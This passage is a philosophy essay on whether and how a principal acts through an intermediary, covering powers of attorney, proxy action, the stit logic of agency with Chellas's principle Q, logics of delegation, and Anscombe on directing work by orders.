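Suppose that Ann also owns a house. On Monday, before going abroad, she signs a power of attorney, a document that authorises Ben to sell the house for her. On Thursday, while Ann is asleep in another time zone, Ben signs the documents that transfer it to a buyer. Ludwig says of such a case, "He signs the documents, but I sell the house."

The law supports this description. According to Singapore Law Watch, an agent can bind the principal to a contract and dispose of the principal's property, generally because the principal has authorised these acts and the agent has agreed. Ben's signature could transfer the house only because Ann had given him the power to do so.

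It is less obvious when Ann sold the house. She did her part on Monday, but there might not have been a buyer then, and there would have been no sale if Ben had missed the meeting on Thursday. The house changed hands on Thursday, but Ann did nothing that day. Ludwig's account suggests that, although the house changed hands at one moment, Ann's act of selling it consists of two events three days apart, with its first stage on Monday and its last on Thursday. This gap is no stranger than the delay between Donald's shot and Alvin's death.

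If Ann withdraws the power on Wednesday and Ben signs anyway, the last stage is no longer connected to the first. Many legal systems will still hold Ann to the sale if the buyer could not have known that she had changed her mind. They do this to protect the buyer, which is a good reason to make the sale binding. But it is a poor reason to think that Ann performed the sale, because she had withdrawn from it before it took place.

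Ludwig tests how much authorisation matters by comparing a power of attorney with a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian signs documents, and others accept that she does so in the child's name. But the child never authorised anyone, and we say that the guardian acts for the child, not that the child buys and sells the assets. Evidence from usage proved unreliable for "build" and "kill", but here it matches a difference in what the represented people did, since Ann signed something and the child did not.

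In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken say that a proxy receives some of the principal's claims, duties and powers and acts on them in the principal's place. The principal remains their primary bearer but cannot use them while the arrangement lasts. If a client puts a lawyer in charge of some property, for example, the lawyer can sell it, but the client cannot do so without first withdrawing the authorisation. Similarly, someone who has transferred a vote to a proxy can no longer cast it. Ludwig says that the client sells the property through the lawyer, whereas Edlich and Vandieken say that the lawyer sells it in the client's stead.

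Edlich and Vandieken's description of a proxy as replacing the principal fits proxy voting well, since there is only one vote to cast. It fits Perino less well, because Bush could have read the statement about Hyde himself. Similarly, an owner who grants an ordinary power of attorney can still sell the property herself. Edlich and Vandieken allow that the degree of replacement varies and that a principal may keep important powers. But if a principal can keep her powers and still act through a proxy, replacement cannot be what makes the proxy's act count as hers.

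### The prime minister at gunpoint

The idea that one person's act can count as another's is much older than this debate. *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash* quotes Thomas Hobbes's definition of a person as someone whose words or actions people consider either as his own or as representing someone else's. Hobbes called the first kind of person natural and the second artificial.

In 1979 the philosopher David Copp introduced the term "secondary action" for an action that we attribute to one agent on the basis of what another has done. According to Garcia-Godinez, Copp holds that the intermediary's act constitutes the principal's. Ben's signing would then constitute Ann's selling of the house, just as moving a queen to a certain square can constitute checkmating an opponent, though in chess the same person performs both acts.

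*The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (Botting, 2011) discusses one of Copp's later examples. Kidnappers hold a prime minister at gunpoint and tell her to release a prisoner or die. Only she has the authority to release prisoners, and she exercises it. Since she acts as the government's representative, the government has released the prisoner. Copp argues that she has an excuse, because her life was in danger, but that the government has none. The government can therefore be responsible for the release even though the prime minister is not.

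Critics' replies were mainly about blame. Seumas Miller argued that the government was not morally responsible for the release, because the other ministers did not know about the kidnapping and could not have prevented the release. Ludwig thought that the prime minister was to blame, because she had accepted her office voluntarily and its duties outweighed her wish to survive, though there might be no point in punishing her. Botting sided with Copp and objected that Miller had assumed, rather than proved, that a government cannot be responsible unless its members are.

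Both replies are consistent with the government having released the prisoner. The act can be the government's even though the prime minister acted out of fear and her colleagues knew nothing about it, because her power to release prisoners comes from the rules of government. Botting notes that this assumes those rules still hold when someone is pointing a gun at her. If a signature made under threat is void under the rules, the prisoner may go free without the government having released him.

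The example shows that a principal need not do anything at the time the proxy acts, but not that the proxy's act is the principal's whole act. *Proxy Responsibility* criticises Copp on this point, arguing that the principal's authorisation is one part of the act and the proxy's execution is the other.

Copp could answer that authorisation is a background condition, like the traffic rule that allows a driver to signal a turn by extending an arm. The rule is not part of the driver's signal. But Ann's authorisation is something she did, whereas the driver did not make the traffic rule. The guardian's case also counts against Copp's view. If the intermediary's signature could by itself constitute a sale by the person represented, it would be hard to explain why the child has not sold anything.

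### Authorisation plus execution

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez builds on Ludwig's work and defines a proxy action as one made up of two intentional events. The principal authorises the proxy, and the proxy carries out the authorised action. Each contributes a part, but the principal is the author of the whole action if the proxy stays within the power that the authorisation created. If the proxy exceeds that power, as may happen when a spokesperson improvises, the proxy is the author instead.

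He prefers to say that the principal acts "through" a proxy rather than "by means of" one, because a proxy is an autonomous agent and not an instrument. The principal and the proxy may also act for different reasons. A company might use a spokesperson because she is good at the job, while she speaks because she has accepted the role. On Roxin's theory, by contrast, the leaders were killers because they could rely on their subordinates almost as they would on a machine.

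Garcia-Godinez also distinguishes authorship from what he calls ownership. If an employee carelessly injures someone, the employer may have to pay, but the employer only owns the consequences, as a dog's owner does when the dog bites. He adds that an employee's relationship with an employer does not rest on authorisation. That is too simple for many jobs. A shop assistant sells goods in the shop's name, so she is both an employee and a proxy. If she sells a customer a kettle, the shop has sold it. If she drops the kettle on the customer's foot, the shop may have to pay for the injury, but it has not dropped the kettle.

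The account leaves open why only Ann is the author of the sale if she and Ben both contribute to it. Two chess players both contribute to a game and both play chess, so we might expect Ann and Ben both to be authors. Garcia-Godinez can reply that the author is the person whose power the proxy exercises. This is a good reply for a sale, since the power to transfer the house was Ann's. It also means that authorship requires a power to pass on, which affects what he says about killing.

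### Whether a killing can be done by proxy

Suppose one man orders Brian to kill Scott, and Brian does. Garcia-Godinez says calling this killing Scott by proxy would be loose language. A principal can authorise only what he can do himself under the relevant rules, which may be legal, moral or merely conventional. Someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Likewise, he argues, nobody can authorise a crime, so nobody can kill by proxy. The man who gave the order may be complicit in the murder, but in his view complicity is a different relationship, because it means taking part in a wrong.

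An anonymous reviewer of the article raised the case of criminal organisations and government agencies whose leaders "authorise" assassinations. A mafia boss may hold an office with recognised powers, and everyone in the organisation may accept that only he can approve a killing. Garcia-Godinez answers that this is delegation, in which a superior assigns someone a task or forces him to do it. He compares it to a board game in which one player "authorises" another to buy a country for her. After the game, she has no claim to the country. The boss's authorisation likewise has no force outside the criminal world, and since the law regulates killing, we have to ask what the law allows.

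The comparison does not help him as much as he needs. Within the game, the first player has bought a country through the second, and the other players must treat it as hers. Garcia-Godinez includes games among the informal systems of rules under which people can act by proxy. When the game ends, she loses her claims, but the purchase was still hers. If the mafia's rules are like the rules of a game, the boss does act through the hitman under those rules. He might, for example, punish a traitor in the organisation's name.

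Garcia-Godinez's argument also seems to confuse two ways of being unable to authorise something. A person may lack the power to do it, or may have the power but not be permitted to use it. Suppose the owner of an off-licence tells a sales agent to sell beer to 15-year-olds. The sale is a crime, and nobody may authorise it. But the owner has beer to sell, the agent sells it in the owner's name, and it would be natural to say that the owner sold beer to children. If the sale didn't count as the owner's because it was illegal, owners could avoid being sellers by giving only illegal instructions.

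His own examples also imply that wrongdoing does not by itself prevent someone from acting by proxy. He holds that when a principal sells a defective property through an estate agent and both know about the defect, both are to blame for a proxy action. He also discusses companies that make unethical announcements through their proxies. Singapore Law Watch notes that an agent's acts sometimes make the principal liable for a civil wrong, though being liable for a wrong is not the same as having committed it.

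A better argument supports his conclusion about killing. Selling a house requires a legal power, so without authorisation Ben's signature would transfer nothing. Killing requires no such power. Brian's shot kills Scott whether or not anyone has authorised it, so authorisation does not help make it a killing. On this argument, the man who gave the order has not killed by proxy. The argument does not depend on murder being illegal, so it also applies to lawful acts that need no power, such as cooking dinner. A host can ask a caterer for a meal and permit them to use the kitchen, but cannot transfer a power to cook.

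Capital punishment is a harder case, because a state can authorise an executioner to kill. The authorisation makes the killing an execution. A private person who gave the prisoner the same injection would kill him but not execute him. We can therefore say that the state executes prisoners through its officers, just as it enters into treaties through them, while the officer gives the injection. But an execution is also a killing, so anyone who says that the state executed the prisoner will find it natural to add that the state killed him. Authorisation explains at most why the execution was the state's.

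The border killings show why it is risky to make authorship depend on legality. Garcia-Godinez denies that government agencies can authorise crimes, but he makes an exception for laws so contrary to fundamental rights that their validity is doubtful. If East German law had validly permitted the shootings, the leaders could have authorised them and would then have been their authors. If the law was too unjust to be valid, the leaders authorised nothing and only the guards were authors. A worse law would thus make the leaders less closely connected to the deaths. Garcia-Godinez can say that the leaders would still be complicit, and he limits his theory to legitimate authorisation. But then the claim that nobody kills by proxy follows from that restriction, not from anything about killing.

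### A line for the sale on Ann's tree

On Goldman's definition, one act can generate another only if the same agent performs both. Ben's signature therefore cannot generate Ann's sale, even by convention. Copp's view would require us to drop this restriction, so that a line could run from Ben's signing to Ann's selling. Ludwig's account suggests a way to keep it, because Ann's own contribution can be the lower act:

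- Ann moves her hand.
- Ann signs the power of attorney.
- Ann authorises Ben to sell the house.
- Ann sells the house.

The top line is a case of conventional generation. The conditions C*, which together with the lower act entail the higher one, include Ben's signing on Thursday and the rule that a signature under a power of attorney transfers the owner's property. Without C*, Ann would still have authorised Ben but would not have sold the house, and she would not have sold it if she had not authorised him. Goldman already allows another person's act to be among the conditions, since a person can outjump George only if George has jumped.

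The definition's clause about time is more of a problem. If Ann sold the house on Thursday, her selling it came after her authorising it. If she sold it over the whole period from Monday to Thursday, the authorisation was the first part of the selling. The clause rules out both. But the second difficulty also arises for Donald if his killing of Alvin lasted until Alvin died, because the shooting would then be the first part of the killing. So the delay is a reason to revise the clause about time, not to deny that Ann sold the house.

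We cannot construct a line for killing in the same way, because hiring an assassin counts as killing only if a rule like the BGH's makes it count. A house, by contrast, changes owners only under rules. Once Ann's ownership has passed to the buyer under those rules, through the power she gave Ben, there is no further physical act of selling that she could have left undone.

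## An order to open a door: what the logic of agency allows

Opening a door requires no legal power, unlike selling a house. So if Ann tells Ben to open a door and he does, authorisation cannot explain how she might have opened it. The old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* ("whoever acts through another acts himself") would cover both cases. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, states a formula that captures the maxim, so we can check whether the formula follows from a general account of agency.

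The account comes from a branch of logic that studies sentences such as "Ann sees to it that the door is open". In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 described doing something as making something the case or not the case. In 1969 Chellas published what Belnap thinks was the first such logic with rules for when its sentences are true. Belnap and Michael Perloff later developed a version known as stit, short for "sees to it that".

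### Choices and guarantees

The logic starts from a moment with one past and many possible futures. A history is the past together with one of those futures. An agent's options at that moment divide the histories into groups. When Ben opens a door, he rules out every history in which he leaves it shut, but he does not settle which of the others will happen, so it may still rain or stay dry that afternoon.

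An agent sees to it that something is the case if the agent's choice meets two conditions:

- It is the case in every history that belongs to the choice.
- It is not the case in at least one history that was possible when the agent chose.

Ben sees to it that the door is open by opening it. He does not see to it that it rains, because his choice does not settle whether it rains. Nor does he see to it that two and two make four, because that could not have been otherwise.

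When several agents choose at the same moment, the logic also requires that every combination of their choices be possible. This rule is called independence. If Ann has two options and Ben has three, there must be at least one history for each of the six combinations. So no one's choice can remove an option that another person has at that same moment.

This logic describes agents, their choices and what those choices guarantee. Unlike Goldman's trees, it does not contain acts. We can therefore use it to test whether Ann's order guarantees what Ben does, but not to determine directly whether she performs an act of opening.

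### Chellas's principle Q

If we write [a]A for "a sees to it that A", Chellas's formula, which he calls Q, is:

[a][b]A → [a]A

Under Q, if a sees to it that b sees to it that A, then a sees to it that A. Chellas remarks in a footnote that Q expresses the legal maxim, and adds that a sees to it "too", since b also does.

Q follows from the two conditions. Suppose Ann's choice guarantees that Ben sees to it that the door is open. Whenever Ben sees to this, the door is open, so Ann's choice also guarantees that the door is open. Ben can see to it only if the door might have stayed shut, so Ann meets the second condition too.

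Q applies to Ann only if she can see to it that Ben sees to something, so this apparent proof of the maxim depends on whether she can.

### Four histories

Suppose Ann can either stay silent or order Ben to open the door, and Ben can either open it or leave it shut. Nobody else is there, and the door opens whenever Ben tries to open it. To keep the example simple, they choose at the same moment. Independence requires all four combinations of their choices to be possible.

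| | Ben opens the door | Ben leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives the order | Open | Shut |
| Ann stays silent | Open | Shut |

The first column contains the histories in which Ben chooses to open the door. The door is open in both of those histories and shut in the second column, so Ben sees to it that the door is open.

Ann's choice to give the order covers the two histories in the first row, and in one of them Ben leaves the door shut. Her order therefore does not guarantee that the door is open, let alone that Ben sees to it. Even in the history where Ben opens the door, Ann sees to it only that she has given an order.

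It makes no difference how likely Ben is to obey, because even if he obeys 999 times in 1,000, the history in which he doesn't is still possible. It also doesn't matter whether his choice is voluntary in Hart and Honoré's sense, because a threat makes refusing worse for him but leaves it among his options.

### The proof

The result does not depend on this example. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, give a short proof that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to anything. A version for agents who choose at the same moment goes like this:

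1. Suppose Ann sees to it that Ben sees to it that A.
2. By the second condition, there is a possible history in which Ben does not see to it that A. Call the choice he makes there his idle choice.
3. By independence, some history combines Ann's actual choice with Ben's idle choice.
4. In that history, Ben sees to it that A, because Ann's choice guarantees that he does. But he also does not, because whether Ben sees to something depends only on which choice he makes, and he does not see to A by making his idle choice. This is a contradiction.

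Chellas's paper contains a longer version, based on a proof that Belnap sent him in a 1990 letter. Chellas found the result "astonishing" and asked why one agent should not be able to see to it that another sees to something, for example in a chain of command.

For two different agents, then, Q is true because its first half is always false. Such a conditional is true whatever its second half is, so the formula would still be valid if we replaced the second half of Q with "a does *not* see to it that A". The logic therefore neither supports nor refutes the legal maxim.

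Dropping the second condition, which Chellas thought was not part of the meaning of "sees to it that", does not help much. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, note that one agent can then see to it that another sees to something, but only if that thing is inevitable. Ann could see to it that Ben sees to it that two and two make four, but she still could not see to it that Ben sees to it that the door is open.

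The proof is correct, but it does not show that Ann did not open the door, because people often do things that their choices do not guarantee. If there is a real possibility that the bulb will fail when Davidson's man flips the switch, he does not see to it that the light is on. He still turns on the light if the bulb works. If a principal did not perform an act simply because her order did not guarantee it, then the man would not have turned on the light either. The proof therefore rules out only one argument for counting Ann as the doer, that she made it certain that Ben would act.

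### What an order can guarantee

Belnap and Perloff accept that ordinary speakers say things like "the Queen saw to it that d'Artagnan retrieved her diamonds", an example from *The Three Musketeers*. Since the Queen cannot have guaranteed what d'Artagnan did, they say that she guaranteed an obligation instead. By giving him the order, she saw to it that he was obliged to see to it that the diamonds came back.

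This reading fits the logic, because d'Artagnan can have an obligation and still fail to meet it. They also hold that an agent who obeys "remains agentive", so d'Artagnan still sees to it that the diamonds are retrieved.

The drawback is that the sentence about the Queen no longer describes what happens to the diamonds. She would have created the same obligation if d'Artagnan had ignored her or drowned on the way. Belnap and Perloff accept this, since they think the point of an order is to create an obligation, not to get people to do things. But Ann wants the door open, and if Ben stays in his chair, she will not think her order has succeeded. An account of acting through others has to distinguish the orders people carry out from those they ignore, and the obligation is the same in both cases.

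### Giving the order first

The difficulty remains when we replace the simultaneous choices in the table with an order that comes before the act, as real orders do. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor 2014) proves this. Suppose Ann gives the order at noon and thereby guarantees that Ben will see to it, a minute later, that the door is open. Then by the time Ben chooses, the door will be open in every history still possible. But Ben can see to it that the door is open only if it might still stay shut, and Ann's guarantee would rule that out.

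This proof uses the rule that nobody can choose now between two histories that separate only later, not independence. At noon, Ann cannot choose between histories that separate only when Ben makes his choice a minute later.

By acting first, she can still guarantee that Ben will not open the door, for example by locking it at noon. In an example from Belnap and Perloff, a count kidnaps a woman and so sees to it that she does not keep an appointment. A principal can also narrow someone's options to a few. In another of their examples, Cardinal Richelieu makes a prisoner choose between agreeing to spy on his own wife and going back to his cell. The Cardinal sees to it that the prisoner does one or the other, but not that he agrees to spy. An earlier agent can therefore remove any number of another person's options, but if only one remains, that person no longer sees to the result.

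### Counting on the other person's preferences

Lorini and Sartor avoid the contradiction by weakening what the first agent guarantees. They start from the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that someone acts freely if he would have acted differently had he chosen to. On this view, a free choice can still be predictable.

By their definition, one agent influences another to do something if the first sees to it that any rational choice by the second will lead to his doing it. "Rational" here means only that the choice fits the agent's own preferences. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and the second person to choose likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either remaining fruit, but only the banana fits his preferences, so the first has influenced him to eat the banana.

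They also define strong influence, which requires that the second person, acting rationally, might not have done the same thing anyway. The fruit example meets this requirement, because if the first person had eaten the banana, the second would have eaten the apple. If the room is so stuffy that Ben would have opened the door without being asked, Ann's order may influence him, but not strongly.

The definition fits a willing assistant well. Suppose Ben would rather open a door than annoy his employer, Ann. Her order then guarantees that he will open it if he chooses rationally, though he remains free to refuse. The definition also allows for chains in which one agent influences a second to influence a third, much as the National Defence Council gave the minister a reason to issue orders.

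But Lorini and Sartor's principles imply that if Ann influences Ben to open the door, she does not see to it that the door is open. When Ben chooses, the door might still stay shut, which would be impossible if Ann had guaranteed that it would be open. So whenever one agent influences another to bring something about, the first does not see to it, and the equivalent of Q for influence is false.

Influence also covers more than acting through someone. The person who ate the apple may not have cared what happened to the banana or said anything. Inducement requires the second person to understand what the first said or did and to act partly for that reason. We would need to add conditions like these before we could use influence to distinguish a principal from anyone who happens to change another person's options.

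### Logics built for delegation

Other logicians start with delegation and choose their rules to fit it. In *A Logic of Delegation* (2009), Norman and Reed adopted Q as an axiom in a logic for software agents that pass tasks to one another. Their logic does not represent choices as groups of histories, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it.

Their version of Q is about responsibility. They use one symbol for an agent's performing an action and another for an agent's being responsible for its being done. An agent can be responsible for an action by ordering someone else to do it. Applied to Ann and Ben, their account of an order has four steps:

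1. Ann orders Ben to make sure that someone opens the door.
2. Ben carries out the order wholeheartedly, which means that he keeps a plan for doing so and acts on it. (Norman and Reed take this idea from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. It rules out success by accident.)
3. By a rule of the logic, Ann is then responsible for Ben's being responsible for the opening.
4. By Q, Ann is responsible for the opening.

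Ben might also pass the task to a third person. If Ann wants him to do it himself, she can add to her order that he must not make anyone else responsible for it.

This means that the first half of Q is now often true, so Q often applies. But Norman and Reed assume Q instead of deriving it, so their logic cannot be evidence for the legal maxim. Q also implies only that Ann is responsible for the opening, not that she opened the door. Their logic has separate symbols for being responsible and for performing an action, and no rule derives the second from the first.

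Even as a principle about responsibility, Q needs limits, as one of Norman and Reed's examples shows. A consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family. Their axiom implies that the consultant is responsible for the fact that the murder was possible, which might support a charge of negligence. A stronger axiom would make it possible for the consultant to be responsible for the murder itself, and Norman and Reed sensibly argue against adopting it in most social systems. But the consultant gave no order and wanted no murder, so even the weaker axiom covers people who merely give someone an opportunity, as Kennedy gave Bosque.

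*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007) defines delegation by what the principal wants and believes. In passive delegation, Ann relies on something she thinks Ben may do without her, such as opening the door when he arrives each morning. In active delegation, she wants the door open through Ben's action and believes he will not open it unless she intervenes. She also does not believe that it is already open, or that it will be open whatever Ben does. In the paper's logic, these conditions imply that she intends Ben to see to it that the door is open.

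Intending that Ben will do something does not require guaranteeing that he does it, so there is no contradiction here. The definition captures a real difference between Ann and the person who ate the apple, since Ann has a plan that includes Ben's action. But every part of the definition concerns Ann's state of mind. By this definition, she actively delegates the task as soon as she has these wants and beliefs, before she has spoken and even if the door never opens. We therefore cannot use the definition to determine who opened the door.

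### A machine that always obeys

Suppose Ben is a machine that always opens the door when ordered to and sometimes opens it without an order. We can then delete the history in which Ann gives the order and the door stays shut. Three histories remain, and independence fails because one combination of choices is now impossible.

If the order and the opening happen at the same moment, Ann's choice to give the order contains only one history. In that history, the machine sees to it that the door is open, because the door is open whenever the machine chooses to open it and might have stayed shut. Ann has therefore seen to it that the machine sees to it that the door is open, since the machine might not have done so if she had stayed silent. Q now applies, so both of them see to it that the door is open. Balbiani and colleagues show that dropping independence is the only way to get this result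 for two agents who choose at the same moment. They note that Chellas's original logic did not require independence.

The drawback of dropping independence is that almost anything can count as an agent. The machine could have left the door shut only if Ann had stayed silent. A light switch could meet the same conditions, since it has one position for on and one for off, and Ann determines which position it is in. We could then say that Ann sees to it that the switch sees to it that the light is on. Nobody thinks of a switch as an intermediary in this sense, because it has no options of its own.

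If the machine acts even a moment after the order, it no longer sees to anything. Lorini and Sartor's proof still applies, because it does not depend on independence. The opening is already inevitable when the machine moves, so only Ann has seen to it that the door is open. Her relation to the machine is then the same as that of Davidson's man to a switch that cannot fail, and we no longer need Q to explain how she brought about the result.

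If the machine disobeys once in 1,000 orders, the table again includes a history in which Ann gives the order and the door stays shut, so her order no longer guarantees that the door will open. The same is true if the machine always tries to obey but its motor jams once in 1,000 times. The logic treats a refusal and a jammed motor alike because either one makes that history possible.

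## The director who builds by giving orders: what discretion changes

When Ann ordered Ben to open a door, he could only open it or leave it shut. Most instructions leave the intermediary much more discretion. A bricklayer chooses which brick to pick up next, and someone who sells a car for its owner chooses when to stop haggling. When the intermediary makes most of the decisions, it may seem that the intermediary alone performed the act, even if they obeyed perfectly.

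### A building the director never sees

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines someone who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. The director never sees the site or receives reports from it, yet Anscombe holds that the director knows what is going on there. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, explains this as what Anscombe called practical knowledge, which she thought people have of their own intentional actions without watching themselves. The director knows that the building has a north wall because she decided there would be one and gave the order, whereas an inspector learns this by looking.

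The workers may have ignored the director's orders. Anscombe replied that people can disobey orders, just as they can fail to carry out their own intentions. She had already compared orders and intentions using the example of a man who goes shopping with a list. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in the list, whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. But if a detective followed him and wrote down his purchases, a mismatch would be a mistake in the detective's list.

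Hubbs finds a difference between orders and intentions that the shopping list example obscures. A worker can reject the director's goal while her order still stands, but nobody can disobey her own intention, because a person who rejects a goal no longer intends it. Hubbs suggests that if the whole workforce goes on strike, there may be no sense in which the building is going up, in which case the director cannot know that it is. This seems right, because the director can build without watching or doing the physical work only if other people adopt her aims.

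Her orders must also make a difference. Suppose they get lost in the post, and the workers happen to put up the same building from someone else's plans. Anscombe recalled an image of Wittgenstein's in which leaves say "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Like the leaves' words, the director's orders would match what happened without affecting it, so she would not have built the building.

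Even when the orders arrive, it may be too early to say that the director is building anything. Anscombe noticed that a person may say she is going to London in order to make her uncle change his will, but not that she is making him change it. The less we can take success for granted, the less willing we are to describe an action by its goal. A director with a crew at work can say "I'm building a hospital" even while playing cards, whereas someone who has only written to a builder can say that she wrote in order to have one built.

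### Where the two series meet

Anscombe identified a person's reasons by asking "why?" again and again. Suppose the building is a hospital. The director's answers might run like this:

- She tells the foreman to put up a wall on the north side,
- in order to have a wall there,
- in order to support the roof,
- in order to build a hospital.

A bricklayer on the site gives different answers:

- He spreads mortar,
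- in order to lay a brick,
- in order to build the wall on the north side,
- in order to do the job the foreman gave him,
- in order to earn his wages.

The two series overlap at the wall, which both people want. Spreading mortar and laying bricks belong only to the bricklayer's series, and after the wall the two people's aims differ again. The bricklayer may know that the building will be a hospital without caring whether it is.

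In one version of Anscombe's example, the man at the pump knows that the water is poisoned, but when asked why he pumped it, he answers, "I wanted my pay and just did my usual job." Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, infers that such a man pumps intentionally but can hardly be said to poison anyone intentionally. By the same reasoning, the bricklayer intentionally builds a wall and the plumber intentionally lays pipes, but neither need aim to build a hospital. The director does have that aim, and her plan connects the wall with the pipes. Her aim and plan are a stronger reason to say that she builds the hospital than her having started the process, since the bank that lent the money also helped to start it.

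Asking "how?" takes us through the same series in the opposite direction. The director can say that she is supporting the roof by having a wall built, and that she is having it built by telling the foreman. She can't say how the bricks overlap unless she goes to look, but the bricklayer can. His discretion begins where she can no longer answer "how?" This suggests testing any principal by asking what she could say about the result without seeing it or consulting the intermediary, assuming he did as she told him.

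It is less clear whether the bricklayer acts on his own intention to build the wall or on the director's. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that people who act together can act directly on each other's intentions, much as they act on their own. Someone who decided on Monday to paint the kitchen treats that decision as settled on Saturday and works out where to start. Roth's argument is about companions, such as two people out for a walk, but it also fits a bricklayer who treats the decision to build the wall as settled and works out how to build it. If Roth is right, discretion is an ordinary part of carrying out a plan, whether one's own or another person's.

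### Does an open choice break authorship?

A critic can answer that the woman who painted her kitchen made all the choices herself, some on Monday and some on Saturday, while the director did not choose how the bricks overlap. A principal who leaves a choice open has not made it, and every real act consists of particular choices. A car, for example, has to be sold at a particular price to a particular buyer. If Ben chose the price, the buyer and the day, then Ben made the sale, and Ann contributed only the wish to sell. On this view, a principal is the author of an act only if she dictates every choice in it.

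Ann did not make Ben's choices, as the critic says, but no one decides every detail even of her own acts. The man who turns on the light does not decide how far to bend his finger, because habit settles it. The critic can reply that habit is not another person, whereas Ben weighs reasons of his own. That difference is real, but it shows only that Ben's choices were his own. To show that he alone made the sale, the critic has to assume that whoever settles the details of an act is the only one who performs it.

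Ma treats an intermediary's involvement as a matter of degree. In Ma's example, a boss tells a secretary to get something done. The secretary's only goal may be "whatever the boss wants", but she can reach it by following instructions step by step or by working out the means herself. Ma says the secretary puts more of her own agency into the act when she works out the means.

Giving a secretary more discretion does not make a booking any less the boss's, because the booking is not a fixed quantity that the two of them divide. Suppose one boss says, "Book me seat 14 on the 9.15 to Leeds," and another says, "Get me to Leeds before noon." If each secretary books a ticket, each boss has booked a ticket through a secretary. The first boss also chose the train and the seat, while the second left those choices to the secretary.

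A person who leaves an agent no discretion does not necessarily perform the act either. Kadish, who argued that only the person who carries out a crime commits it, pointed out that some acts, such as escaping from prison or being drunk and disorderly, cannot be performed through anyone else. Ann cannot get drunk through Ben even if she specifies every glass, and no rule can make his drinking count as her being drunk. Kadish also included marrying, which is less convincing, because Montana lets members of the armed forces marry through a stand-in, under a rule that counts the stand-in's "I do" as theirs.

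Ma's discussion of tools gives another reason to doubt the critic. A person can crush a can with her foot, so using a machine is only one of several ways to do it. But printing a document requires some kind of printer, so using one is not a roundabout way of printing. Likewise, a hospital, like a palace, is too big for one person to build, so directing other people is not a roundabout way of building one. The argument has limits, though. Ma accepts that English could gain a special verb for crushing cans by machine, and using the machine would then be the direct way to do what that verb describes.

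### The spokeswoman who chooses her own words

Ludwig gives a fuller reply to the critic in his work on spokespeople. A press secretary cannot have a script for every question. If a reporter misquotes the President and she answers "That's not what he said", the President cannot have intended her to say those words, because he did not know the question was coming. Ludwig accepts this and concludes that we must describe what the President did in more general terms. For example, the President may have denied a charge through her, or explained his position.

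One of Ludwig's examples is a February 2015 interview in which Marie Harf, a State Department spokeswoman, said of the American plan for defeating the Islamic State group, "I think there's a few stages here." Her sentence literally means that she thought there were several stages. The Obama administration asserted through her that its plan had several stages, but it did not assert that she thought so. Harf chose her own words and "I" meant Harf, whereas "I" meant Bush when Perino read out the condolences for Henry Hyde.

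On Ludwig's account, a spokeswoman's freedom affects the descriptions under which her principal acts intentionally. The administration intentionally explained its plan but did not intentionally call the plan's parts "stages", because Harf chose that word. Similarly, the man who turns on the light does not intentionally alert the burglar.

Ludwig concludes from this that a principal may disown anything a spokesperson says that goes beyond her instructions, and any detail more specific than she had in mind. When Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said in April 2017 that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons", nobody took this to be the Trump administration's position. A principal may also endorse an unplanned remark afterwards, but Ludwig adds that this does not make it something she intended at the time.

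One drawback of the rule, which Ludwig recognises, is that it benefits principals who keep their intentions vague. He describes an interview in which Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Trump spokeswoman, was asked whether the President accepted Barack Obama's denial that he had ordered surveillance of Trump. She said that she wasn't "buying" the denial, but that she could not speak for the President. Viewers could take her scepticism as the administration's view, and the administration could later say that it was only hers. The best response is to describe the act more generally. If the administration sent her out expecting her to cast doubt on the denial, then it cast doubt on the denial through her, whatever words she picked.

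Garcia-Godinez considers a less deliberate case in *Proxy Responsibility*. A company authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't tell her which words to use, and she uses derogatory language. He says the company announced the policy but may not be the author of the specific announcement. It may still have to answer for the insult, much as an employer answers for a careless employee.

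His conclusion is sensible, but it does not follow easily from his rule that the principal is the author whenever the proxy stays within her power. The company left the wording to her. If that gave her the power to choose these words, the rule makes the company the author of the insult. If it did not, she went beyond her power, and the rule seems to make her the author of the whole announcement, even though the company's policy is now public. We can avoid this problem by applying the rule separately to each description of what she did. Announcing the policy was within her power and insulting people was not, so the company announced the policy and she insulted people while announcing it.

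Nobody can assert something without meaning to, so if the company did not intend a particular claim in an announcement, it did not make that claim. But an owner can sell something for a sum she never thought of, as when she sends a painting to auction without a minimum price. An agent's discretion can therefore make some descriptions of what the principal did false, while others remain true but describe something the principal did not intend.

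### Three ways of selling Ann's car

Suppose Ann tells Ben that he may sell her car for £8,000 or more, and lets him choose the buyer and the exact price. She means this as a limit on what he is allowed to do.

If Ben bargains honestly and gets £8,400, Ann has sold her car, and has intentionally sold it for at least £8,000. She has also sold it for £8,400, like the owner of the painting, though she never settled on that figure. Ben, not Ann, did the haggling.

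If Ben sells the car for £7,500, the shortfall is only £500, but Ann did not authorise a sale at that price. The most accurate account is that Ben sold her car without her authority. If Ann had instead set £8,000 as a target by saying "Try to get £8,000", Ben would have carried out her instruction with a disappointing result, and she would have sold her car for less than she hoped. An intermediary can therefore make exactly the same contract by doing badly within his instructions or by going outside them.

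Ann might also hear about the £7,500 and accept it. Lawyers call this ratification, and courts generally treat the contract as if Ann had authorised Ben from the start. The rule helps the buyer, who needs to know when he became the owner. But later approval does not change earlier intentions, as Ludwig observes about spokespeople, so what Ann did on Friday was accept a sale that Ben had made on Thursday.

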